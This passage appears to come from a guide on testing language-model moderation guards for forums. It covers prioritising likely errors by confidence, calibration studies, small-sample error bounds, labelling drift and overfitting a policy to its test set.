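Lee and Kahng's tool generates its test cases, which suits a chatbot that has no users yet. A forum owner already has plenty of comments and needs to know which ones to read. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, using the classifiers of the time. They were interested in programs such as personal email filters, where only the user can say whether a message is in the right place. Few users will check more than a handful of messages, so the software should show the most likely mistakes first.

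The researchers tried three ways of choosing which messages to show first. Selection by confidence starts with the messages for which the classifier assigns the lowest probability to its chosen label. Selection by dissimilarity starts with the messages least like those in the classifier's training data. Selection by lack of relevant features starts with the messages that contain the fewest of the 20 words that best help the classifier tell the categories apart.

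*Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2011) first described the interface, called WYSIWYT/ML. The name comes from "What You See Is What You Test", an earlier method for testing spreadsheets. The screen lists messages with their predicted topics, and a darker green square means a higher priority for testing. The square also shows the reason for the priority: a pie chart of the topic probabilities, a fishbowl that is fuller for more unusual messages, or a count of relevant words. Users tick correct predictions and put a cross on wrong ones, and they can ignore the suggested order.

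Forty-eight people, none of them computer science majors, tested a classifier that sorted old newsgroup posts into cars, motorcycles, computers and religion. They spent ten minutes with each guided version and ten with an unguided one, with a new set of 200 messages each time. The classifier was 85% accurate, so each set had 30 mistakes to find.

| Messages shown as priorities | Mistakes found, out of 30 | People who found one hard case |
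|---|---|---|
| None (unaided) | 6.5 | not reported |
| Lowest confidence | 12.2 | 9 of 24 |
| Least like the training data | 10.3 | 11 of 25 |
| Fewest relevant words | 10.0 | 19 of 23 |

People found nearly twice as many mistakes when the software pointed out the low-confidence messages, though they still missed more than half. With this guidance, people who tested more messages also found more mistakes. Groce and colleagues found no evidence of this link when people chose messages themselves.

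Besides ordering the messages differently, the guided software applied each judgement a participant made to similar messages with the same predicted topic. About 55 user actions therefore covered 117 of the 200 messages. The automatic ticks were right 92% of the time, but ticking every message without reading it would have been right 85% of the time. Only 19% of the automatic crosses were right. This shortcut looks risky for a guard, since a near miss can share most of its words with a violation.

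Before recruiting anyone, Groce and colleagues had compared the methods automatically on newsgroup posts, news stories and emails, using two kinds of classifier. All three methods found more mistakes than random choice for every combination of data and classifier. In one case, the classifier was wrong on only 3.5% of all the news stories but 63% of the low-confidence ones that the software picked. The advantage was smaller when people did the testing, partly because they could test whatever they liked.

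The researchers also simulated two approaches that a person might find natural: testing the most typical examples of each category, and testing messages full of its telltale words. Both usually did no better than random choice, and sometimes did worse, because even a poor classifier gets typical examples right. The same reasoning applies to the single blatant violation in F5's training exercise, and it fits the 3.1% failure rate that Lee and Kahng measured for typical comments.

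### Mistakes made with high confidence

Selection by confidence puts the mistakes a classifier makes confidently at the bottom of the list, where testers are likely to miss them. Groce and colleagues call these "surprise failures". The hard case in the table, a short post asking for information about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship, is one of them. It belonged under religion, but the classifier confidently labelled it as computers. Only 9 of 24 people found it when the software prioritised low-confidence messages. The post contained none of the 20 relevant words, so selection by lack of relevant features gave it the highest priority, and 19 of 23 people found it.

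One post can't establish which method best finds confident mistakes, but the automated experiments provide more evidence. Selection by confidence became useless as the classifier's confidence in its mistakes rose. Selection by dissimilarity found significantly more confident mistakes than random choice in three of the six combinations of data and classifier. It did badly on one set of newsgroups with overlapping subjects, probably because most mistakes there were posts that could plausibly belong to more than one group.

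Classifiers make different kinds of mistakes on ambiguous and unfamiliar content. If a comment could be either banter or an insult, a classifier may give the two labels similar probabilities, and this low confidence will reveal the problem. A threat in new slang may look like harmless chat about a game, and the classifier can pass it with high confidence even though it was trained on nothing similar. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) draws the same distinction for neural networks and combines a measure of uncertainty with a measure of how unusual the input is, because each tends to miss the errors that the other finds.

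### Confidence in guards built on language models

An author can't apply all three methods to a guard that follows a written policy. The guard has not learned the policy from labelled examples, and the author usually can't see the data used to train the underlying model. That rules out measuring dissimilarity from the training data or finding the 20 most useful words. The author could instead look for comments unlike those already in the test set. This would widen the test, but it wouldn't show what the model has not learned.

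Confidence is easier to obtain. Some models expose token probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to the word or symbol for its verdict. Otherwise, the author can ask the model to rate its confidence, for instance from 1 to 10.

Either number can be unreliable in two ways. It may be badly calibrated, so that verdicts with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time. Or it may rank verdicts badly, so that mistakes get as much confidence as correct answers. Only the ranking matters for choosing test cases. If every correct verdict had 99% confidence and every wrong one had 95%, the confidence in the wrong verdicts would be far too high, but an author who sorted verdicts from lowest to highest confidence would still find all the mistakes first.

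*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both properties on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. Ranking items by confidence still helped separate errors from correct answers, but how much it helped varied widely between models. When Hu removed the half of the items with the lowest confidence, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo-2-7B's fell only from about 32% to 24.7%. These figures imply that the confident half still contained about a quarter of Gemma's mistakes and nearly two-fifths of OLMo's.

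Llama-3.1-8B is a more extreme example. It flagged 85% of the harmless items, and its confidence on them differed from its accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points. These are older open-weight models, and newer ones may rank their errors better. But the author can't tell from a confidence score alone whether the model resembles Gemma or OLMo.

Token probabilities ranked mistakes better than stated confidence did for all six models, although stated confidence was better calibrated. An author might therefore trust stated confidence because its numbers look more realistic, even though token probabilities are better for choosing which comments to read.

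How well a model's confidence indicates a correct verdict depends on the content as well as the model. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured how often the right verdict had the higher token probability in pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. Chance would give 50%. The result ranged from 82% to 91% across models on English text, and from 62% to 85% on short videos in 12 languages, so confidence was a weak indicator for some models on the videos.

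Bachar and colleagues also found that asking models to reason step by step inflated their confidence and worsened their calibration. This is a concern for guards such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which write out their reasoning before the verdict. In Hu's results, however, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason was much better calibrated than the original and ranked its mistakes better. The effect probably depends on how the model learned to reason, so an author can't assume that reasoning will improve or worsen calibration.

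In the same work, Bachar and colleagues also used a simpler technique that needs no access to probabilities. They let the model answer that the evidence was insufficient or that the policy's definition didn't settle the case. These answers helped identify verdicts that needed human review, including some where an ambiguous policy might otherwise have made the model confidently wrong. A guard's author could add similar options and first read the comments that receive those answers. The researchers' full method is less practical for a non-expert because it also trains a separate program on hundreds or thousands of labelled verdicts.

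Many commercial guards return only a verdict. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, used a second model to look for a guard's mistakes. They gave GPT-5.4 a piece of content, the guard's verdict and ten labelled examples from other datasets, and asked whether the verdict was correct. The test used 13 datasets, mostly of harmful requests and attempts to manipulate AI systems. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model was wrong on 31% of the items, averaged across the datasets. When GPT-5.4 judged a verdict wrong, it was right about 70% of the time, and it identified two-thirds of the mistakes. Someone who read only the items GPT-5.4 flagged would see mistakes more than twice as often as someone who read items at random.

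The same check worked less well on Qwen3Guard, where only 54% of the verdicts that GPT-5.4 rejected were wrong. On 6 of the 13 datasets, it did better than assuming the guard is always right, compared with 10 for gpt-oss-safeguard. The datasets also used general safety labels rather than one author's policy. If a second model misreads a custom policy in the same way as the guard, it will approve the guard's mistakes and the author won't see them.

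On the running example's forum, an author who read 20 random comments would expect to find about one wrong verdict, almost certainly a false alarm. Missed violations are much harder to find, because only 50 of the roughly 47,000 comments the guard lets through each day are violations, or about one in 940. Guidance could save the most work here, for instance by showing the unflagged comments with the lowest confidence first. But none of these experiments tested people on mistakes that rare, and Groce and colleagues' participants were looking for 30 mistakes in every 200 messages.

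The best order also depends on what the guard's author wants to learn. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) repeated earlier experiments on 17 models that classify computer code. Measures of uncertainty were again good at finding failures early, although the results varied considerably between tasks and models. For estimating overall accuracy, measures based on how a model represents its inputs generally worked better, and several selection methods did no better than a simple random sample. An author who builds a test set by first reading the comments the guard is least sure about will find many of its mistakes, but can't use the error rate on that test set to estimate how often the guard is wrong on the forum.

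## What a handful of hand-picked examples can prove

Most hand-built test sets are also a poor guide to a guard's error rate. How much that matters depends on whether the tester wants to find faults, check that a revised policy hasn't broken anything, or estimate how often the guard errs in use. These goals are easy to confuse because a single list of examples with a single score seems to serve all three.

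### Finding faults and measuring how often they occur

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two ways to test software. In "debug testing", the tester looks for inputs likely to make the program fail. In "operational testing", the tester draws inputs in the proportions that occur in real use and sees whether the program fails. Debug testing may find more faults if the tester's hunches are right, but it gives no "technically defensible assessment" of how reliable the program is afterwards.

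The forum guard gives the wrong verdict on about 5% of all comments. An author who tests it on twenty veiled insults and near misses might see it fail on eight. Those failures show the author what to fix, but 40% is far too high an estimate of the guard's overall error rate. Another author might test the same guard on twenty obvious cases and see no failures.

Finding more faults also doesn't always make a program more reliable. Frankl and colleagues compared the two approaches in mathematical models that assume developers fix every failure they see. Each approach did better in some cases. Debug testing did badly when it found faults that almost never occur in use, since fixing them hardly changes how often the program fails. On a forum, fixing how the guard handles a song lyric quoted once a year helps much less than fixing how it handles a common joke.

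However, Frankl and colleagues count a fault as important only if it causes frequent failures, and they acknowledge that the consequences of failures vary greatly. A guard that misses one credible threat may do more harm than one that removes a hundred jokes. It therefore makes sense to look for rare, serious failures, as long as nobody treats the results as an error rate.

### Checking that a revision broke nothing

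Programmers call this regression testing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a small, frozen set of core cases and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model or prompt changes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says a regression set should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. A perfect score is therefore normal, and a drop means something needs attention.

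A hand-picked list can work well as a regression set. The examples don't have to be typical of the forum, because the author is comparing the guard with its own earlier version on the same comments.

A language model may give different verdicts on the same comment from one run to the next. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda for software engineers, treats defining a regression in such a system as an open problem. If a guard repeats its usual verdict 98% of the time on each of twenty comments, about a third of reruns will show at least one changed verdict even when nobody has touched the policy. An author who sees a new failure after an edit should run the old policy again, and the new one several times, before blaming the edit.

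### From "it passed" to "it will rarely err"

Estimating the error rate is harder, and authors often do it without noticing. They reason roughly that the guard handled all their examples correctly and that those examples are like the content it will process, so it will rarely make mistakes.

Even a pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because it usually means that the guard gave the right verdict once, on one wording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on easy questions, using 136 families of four questions each. The questions within a family differed only in details such as names, word order or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the average success rate fell to 85.8%.

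This partly helps someone testing a guard, because the models' mistakes were concentrated in certain families. If mistakes were scattered at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time, and the models did much better than that. A pass is therefore some evidence that the guard will also handle close variants, and a failure suggests that it will fail on some of them. The exact figures may not carry over to guards, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

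The claim that the examples resemble real content depends on the author's sense of which cases are alike. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of judgement in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 such judgements. For most randomly paired questions, people didn't change their estimate. They did generalise between questions that seemed related, but models' performance doesn't always follow the same pattern. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who saw it do well on the first two would probably trust it with the third.

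Vafa and colleagues then used these judgements to predict where people would choose to rely on different models. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident in them after a short interaction. The study used exam-style questions and models from 2024 or earlier, but a guard's author can easily become overconfident in the same way. After watching the guard catch a threat hidden in a poem, the author may assume it will catch one hidden in a compliment.

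*HateCheck* (2020) is a collection of short tests for hate speech detectors, each targeting one kind of expression. The paper says that a good result shows only that a model lacks that particular weakness, and it recommends using the tests alongside real hate speech, not instead of it.

Even if the guard passed and the examples were a fair sample of the inputs it will receive, that would show it will rarely err only if there were enough examples.

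### How much ten clean results rule out

Suppose that the guard's true error rate on some kind of content is p. It passes one randomly drawn case with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

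If the true error rate were any higher than this, n tests with no errors would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this rate a one-sided 95% upper bound. It is close to 3/n when n is fairly large (the "rule of three").

| Random cases with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
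| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications. They looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died because the surgeon had injured a major blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. They concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

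A guard's author has to apply the bound separately to violations and acceptable content. Even if the author had drawn the twenty test comments at random and the forum guard had got them all right, the result would still be compatible with missing 26% of violations or flagging 26% of acceptable comments. On the forum, that would mean up to about 130 missed violations and 12,800 false alarms a day.

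The forum guard isn't that bad, but it is imperfect and could still get a perfect score by chance. It catches 90% of violations, so it catches all ten in the test with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. It correctly passes 95% of acceptable comments, so it flags none of the ten acceptable comments with probability 0.95^10, or 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 21% chance that an author who tested this guard on ten random violations and ten random acceptable comments would see no mistakes.

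An excellent guard, with 98% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would get a perfect score about 74% of the time. That is only about 3.5 times as often as the forum guard would. A perfect score should therefore make the author more optimistic, but it can't show which of the two guards is on the forum.

These bounds use only the test results. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object to that in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, saying it is "better to be candid than conservative". They argue that people usually know something about a risk before they start counting, and that ignoring this knowledge to be cautious can backfire when the cautious figure is used in later decisions.

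Suppose someone building a guard knows that similar guards miss about 20% of violations, and gives that figure about as much weight as two misses in ten earlier cases. Ten new cases without a miss would make the total two in twenty, so the best estimate would fall to 10%. This estimate is more useful than a worst case of 26%, but it depends on having a good reason to start at 20%, which someone who has never used a guard before may not have.

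### Error bars on small scores

Most tests of a guard produce at least one mistake, and then the author needs an interval around the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) urged researchers to report such intervals for language models. The usual formula takes the score and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(score × (1 − score) ÷ n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this formula breaks down for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.)

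The fault is easiest to see when a model gets everything right. The standard error is then zero, so the interval has no width, which implies that the model never errs. Bowyer and colleagues show this on a real benchmark of 20 questions, where other intervals extended above 100%. In their simulations, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

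They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0 and 100% and keeps a sensible width when the observed rate is near either limit. In the earlier example, the forum guard caught eight of ten violations and flagged one of ten acceptable comments. The 95% Wilson interval is 49% to 94% for its recall and 2% to 40% for its false-positive rate. These intervals contain the true values, 90% and 5%, but also values so poor that nobody would want to use the guard.

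Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reaches similar conclusions from a larger set of simulations and also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, because they were overconfident nearly everywhere. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would give none for ten violations. But that cutoff is only loosely based on the simulations, and Bowyer and colleagues found the Wilson interval reliable on even smaller sets, so an interval for ten cases is still meaningful, though very wide.

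Non-experts rarely see how uncertain their test results are. Arawjo notes that two popular evaluation tools, promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, show no measure of uncertainty, and that Arawjo's earlier tool, ChainForge, drew bar charts without error bars.

### Why the bounds fail for examples somebody chose

All of these calculations assume that the test cases were picked at random. A hand-picked example is in the test because the author thought of it, and whatever brought it to mind may also make the example easier or harder for the guard.

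Suppose 60% of the violations on the forum are open insults and 40% are veiled insults. The guard catches 99% of the open insults and 76.5% of the veiled ones, so its overall recall is 90%. An author who writes ten open insults has a 90% chance of seeing the guard catch them all, compared with 35% for ten violations drawn at random from the forum.

Writing more open insults won't help. With 300 of them, the author would expect about three misses, and the Wilson interval for the share of violations missed would run from 0.3% to 2.9%, well below the true share of 10%. The larger test gives a precise estimate of how the guard handles open insults, but it makes the author falsely certain about how the guard handles other violations.

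Pollsters have had the same problem with much larger samples. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. By May 2021, it overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, despite a tiny margin of error. A survey of about 1,000 people that used standard methods to recruit a representative panel came much closer. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey estimated vaccine uptake no more accurately than a random sample of ten people would have.

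Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, agree in their reply, *Big data, big problems*, that it overestimated vaccination. But they defend it because they had built it to detect changes, such as a sudden rise in symptoms in one county, and a biased sample can do that as long as its bias stays roughly constant. The same argument supports using a hand-picked list as a regression set. However, Bradley and colleagues had pointed out that the bias in the vaccination figures grew over the spring, so the trend was wrong too. A regression set can also give a misleading trend if the author keeps adding rules to fix the comments in it, because the guard will then improve on those comments faster than on the rest of the forum.

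Hand-picked examples are also often variations on one another. An author who writes a threat and then rewords it four times has five test cases, but if the guard catches the first, it will probably catch the others. The formulas treat them as five separate pieces of evidence. Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of related questions and found that intervals that ignored the grouping were too narrow, and that the standard correction didn't fix this for small tests.

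The bias can also make a guard look worse than it is, because someone who enjoys trying to fool the guard will collect harder cases than those that usually appear on the forum. An author usually can't tell how much easier or harder a list is than the forum's comments, and so can't convert the guard's score on that list into an error rate for the forum. A random sample avoids this problem but takes far more work. If 1% of comments are violations, an author would have to read about 1,000 comments to find ten.

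### The case for testing on twenty examples anyway

Twenty examples take a few minutes to write and can reveal the worst problems. A guard that missed half of all violations would catch ten random ones in a row only once in 1,024 tries. Many serious faults are even easier to spot, because they come from a misreading of the policy that affects nearly every case. If a clinician bars dosing advice and the guard blocks every message that names a drug, almost any harmless question about medicines will expose the mistake, even if the clinician didn't choose it at random.

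Anthropic makes a similar argument from experience with AI agents. It considers 20 to 50 simple tasks "a great start" if they come from real failures, though teams often put off testing because they think they need hundreds. Early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which show up even in small samples.

Suppose an edit to the policy corrects six verdicts in a test set and spoils none. If the edit were equally likely to correct or spoil each verdict it changed, all six would go the same way only once in 32 tries, so the edit has probably helped with comments of that kind. If it corrects three verdicts and spoils one, the policy's author has learned much less, because four changes would split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time by chance. Twenty examples are enough to recognise a big improvement early on, but not to choose between two fairly good policies.

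Anthropic also advises testing both cases where the system should act and cases where it shouldn't. Its developers had to test both while teaching Claude when to search the web, since a model that searches for almost everything would do well on a test made up only of questions that need a search. For a guard, this means adding ten acceptable comments, which takes almost no effort.

The best argument for a small set is that a failure counts however the author found it. One clear mistake on a comment that a member might plausibly write is enough to disprove the belief that the guard applies the policy as intended. A pass doesn't prove that belief, because it leaves every other comment untested. An author who sees the guard remove "that joke killed me" has found a real fault and can fix it straight away. To learn whether the fault wrongly removes one comment a month or a hundred a day, the author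 has to look at what members write.

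## When one person supplies the rule, the examples and the right answers

An author can read members' comments to see how often a fault occurs, but someone still has to decide which verdicts were wrong. Usually the same person writes the policy, chooses the test comments and decides the right answers, so a gap in that person's thinking can affect all three without showing up as a failed test.

### What makes a test independent

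Test cases are independent of the policy if whoever chose them didn't use the policy to think of them. Labels (the recorded right answers) are independent of the policy if whoever assigned them judged what should happen to each comment without relying on the policy's wording or the guard's verdict. Cases and labels are independent of each other if nobody picked a comment because its answer was obvious.

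For example, a clinician who bars dosing advice from a patients' forum might think of a dose as an amount. The policy then forbids telling people how many tablets or milligrams to take, and every test message names an amount. But members also tell each other to skip their tablets for a few days. The policy doesn't cover these messages, so the guard lets them through, and the test score stays perfect because the test set contains none of them.

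Labels go wrong when the author bases them only on the policy's wording. If the policy bans insults and a member writes "I'm such an idiot", the author would probably leave the comment up. But when labeling it with the policy open, the author may decide it is technically an insult and mark it as a violation. If the guard then flags the comment, the result counts as a success, even though the member would see it as a mistake. Looking at the guard's verdict before choosing a label carries a similar risk.

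People who invent a test comment usually already know how they would label it, so their tests contain few comments that would make them hesitate. A second person can help with little effort, for instance by listing, before reading the policy, ten comments they would want removed.

### Criteria drift

An author's standard can also change during labelling. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift" after watching people use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria in plain language, such as a word limit, and the user edits the list. A model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as code or as instructions for a grading model. Meanwhile, the user grades sample outputs thumbs up or thumbs down. EvalGen keeps the candidates that best match these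 grades and shows the user how closely they match.

Nine practitioners who had built products on language models each spent up to 40 minutes with the tool. In the sample task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants worked out the criteria they needed for grading by doing the grading. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns. Another realised only while grading that they had to decide whether the hashtag #Nike should count as a mention of Nike.

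Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent, without believing that it was bad. The study was small, and its participants were experienced developers judging a model's output rather than other people's comments. Even so, a forum owner who has never had to define an insult seems at least as likely to work out a definition while grading comments.

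Drift can be interpreted as error, meaning that the author had a standard all along but applied it unevenly because of tiredness, or because one comment looked mild after a much worse one. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measured a shift that is hard to explain as a better understanding of the material. People rated ideas in two waves, and their ratings of an unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points. The researchers had also fitted an automatic evaluator to the first wave's ratings and used it to select new AI-generated ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the gain disappeared once the researchers subtracted each person's drift on the unchanged idea.

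Drift can also mean that authors are learning what they want. Shankar and colleagues lean towards this view, comparing their participants to teachers who adjust a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes students make. They also doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw.

How the author should treat old labels depends on whether drift is error or learning. If it is error, the old labels are no worse than the new ones, and the author should relabel doubtful comments without looking at the first answer, then keep the most common answer. If it is learning, the old labels record a standard the author no longer holds. The author should then update the policy and the labels together, because otherwise the guard will lose points for doing what the author now wants.

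Authors can mix a few old comments into each new batch and relabel them to get some idea of whether their labels are changing through error or learning. Changes in both directions with no obvious reason suggest error. Changes that follow a pattern, such as allowing teasing between regular members, suggest learning, and the author should write that pattern into the policy.

A guard's score can also rise because the person testing it changes their mind about what counts as a violation. Shankar and colleagues saw people reinterpret criteria to fit the model's behaviour. A forum owner who keeps seeing the guard miss sarcastic insults may decide that sarcasm is acceptable after all. If both of the missed violations in the running example's test were sarcastic, relabelling them would raise the score from 17 to 19 out of 20 without any change to the guard. The owner may sincerely hold the new standard,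 but should also score older versions of the guard against it before concluding that the latest one is better.

Rereading twenty comments takes a few minutes. For larger collections, *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that uses keywords and similarity of meaning to find old cases that a policy change may affect, so that moderators can update the labels and the reasons for them. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes automatically relabelling items whose labels are clear under the new definition and leaving only the ambiguous ones to people.

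### When other people would choose a different label

Even if an author's standard never changes, other careful people may not share it. In a study by Majumdar and colleagues, two of the researchers first labelled 100 Bluesky posts, discussed every disagreement and wrote down rules for difficult cases. They then separately labelled the full collection of 4,000 posts. Their agreement was high by the usual measure, but not perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

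But on the 1,000 randomly chosen posts, they disagreed about 31, more than the 27 they finally counted as violations. They settled 21 of the 31 by discussion, which also led them to refine their guidelines, and a third researcher decided the other 10. They disagreed more often about posts that Bluesky had moderated (163 of 1,000) and similar posts that it had not (120 of 1,000). Most of the disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance or threats, which a forum's policy is likely to cover. They had no disagreements about the 1,000 posts from verified organisations.

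*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared human moderators' judgements of whether Bluesky posts were rude. Pairs of moderators agreed on 83% to 92% of the posts, and language models agreed with Bluesky's own moderators on 84% to 91%. A guard that matches its author's judgement of rudeness 88% of the time may therefore do about as well as a second moderator.

Working moderators also overrule one another. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million actions in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that about one case in seven was in dispute. That figure overstates disagreement between people, because many disputes arose when a moderator restored a comment that a bot had removed. A racism filter, for example, removed a comment whose writer had jokingly identified as a "europoor". The communities were also mostly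 political or controversial. Trolling, harassment and hate speech were more common among disputed cases than undisputed ones, and spam and formatting issues were less common.

Alipour and colleagues then gave language models each community's rules and asked whether to approve or remove a comment. The best model, Llama 70B, had an average F1 of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had handled without dispute. On cases where human moderators had contradicted each other, it scored about 0.51, and random guessing would have scored about 0.50. It did just as poorly on undisputed bot decisions, so human disagreement isn't the only sign of a difficult case. But an author who tests only comments with obvious answers will probably overestimate how well the guard works.

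How much disagreement matters depends on whose standard the guard is supposed to enforce. If someone is filtering their own inbox, only their opinion counts. On a forum with five moderators, a test labelled by the owner measures agreement with the owner, and the other four moderators might score the same guard differently.

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) recommends splitting a test into items people agree on and items they disagree on, and scoring a model separately on each. A forum owner could ask another moderator to label the same twenty comments independently. If they differ on four, the guard's score on the other sixteen is easier to interpret, and the four show where the owner still has to decide what the policy should say.

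Someone working alone can try a version of Binocular Labeling, a method described in *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025). It involves labeling content under two wordings of the same policy and reviewing the mismatches by hand. If a comment gets different verdicts, the policy may well be unclear about it. This method finds ambiguous wording but won't reveal a kind of violation that both wordings leave out.

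### Revising the policy until the test passes

Suppose the forum guard gets 17 of the author's 20 test comments right. The author adds the three failures to the policy as examples, with the correct answers, and runs the test again. This time the guard gets all 20 right. The author has also held out 200 labelled comments, half of them violations, and hasn't looked at them while revising the policy.

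| | 20 test comments | 200 held-out comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 17 right (85%) | 185 right (92.5%) |
| Policy with the three failures pasted in | 20 right (100%) | 185 right (92.5%) |

On the held-out set, the original guard caught 90 of the 100 violations and wrongly flagged 5 of the 100 acceptable comments. The revised guard caught 92 and wrongly flagged 7. The revision made the guard slightly stricter but no more accurate, even though its test score rose by 15 points. The three pasted comments no longer test anything, because the policy now contains their answers.

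Pasting in examples can still be a good way to explain a rule. Some people who built YouTube comment filters did it, and an EvalGen participant was excited about reusing graded outputs this way. Whoever does this just needs to replace the pasted examples in the test set with new ones of the same kind.

Authors can get a misleading score without pasting anything, by rewording the policy until the guard passes. The forum guard has a 21% chance of a perfect score on ten random violations and ten random acceptable comments. If an author tried ten equally good wordings that made unrelated mistakes, the chance of at least one perfect score would be about 90%. Real rewordings share many of their mistakes, so the chance is lower in practice, but the author may still pick the luckiest version and believe it is the best.

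Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured this problem when a model does the revising. They had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions for two smaller models over up to three rounds, on tasks in areas such as law, mathematics and privacy. They told GPT-5 not to copy the scenarios it had seen into the instructions. In the 17 runs that produced new instructions, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the examples used to choose between versions and 5.2 points on held-out examples, so most of the improvement carried over to the held-out examples.

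The gap between tuning and held-out results was widest on the task most like a guard's, deciding yes or no whether a statement is hearsay under US law. One model's accuracy rose 12 points on the tuning examples but fell 2 points on the held-out ones. The other model's accuracy rose 20 points on the tuning examples but only 2 on the held-out ones. For the first model, eight held-out answers changed from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. With only 25 tuning questions and 49 held-out ones, some answers may have changed by chance. In a separate check, Mitra and Mahmud found that accuracy was 95.3% when they gave the revising model the test examples and 73.4% when they didn't.

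A small test set can also hide a difference between two policies. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of instructions each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracy differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out examples.

Larger sets make overfitting less likely. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) used 150 clinical notes to refine instructions automatically and held out another 150 for testing. Results on the two sets were similar for all three versions of the instructions, but they measured agreement between different prompts rather than accuracy.

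The policy itself can show signs of overfitting. According to *TextReg* (2026), overfitted instructions often grow longer and accumulate narrow rules that fit particular examples. The paper also warns that they can keep doing well on held-out examples from the same source while getting worse on harder or slightly different ones. A held-out set that the policy's author wrote in the same sitting as the test set would have the same gaps, so it might not reveal this decline.

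The score is especially hard to interpret when the test set consists of past failures. Lee and Kahng's tool kept adding failures and similar comments to each participant's test set. Suppose a forum owner collects 30 of the guard's mistakes from members' complaints. The current guard scores 0% on them by definition, even if it is right about 95% of all comments. If a revised policy fixes 24, the score rises to 80%, but the guard's accuracy on the forum may have barely changed. The score is a useful measure of progress on known problems, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones remain.

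Once an author has read the guard's failures on a held-out set and edited the policy to fix them, that set has become part of the working test set, and the author needs new held-out comments. Criteria drift is a reason to label these comments late, after the author's standard has had time to settle, because labels from the first day may make the guard look worse than it is.

### Test cases written by a model

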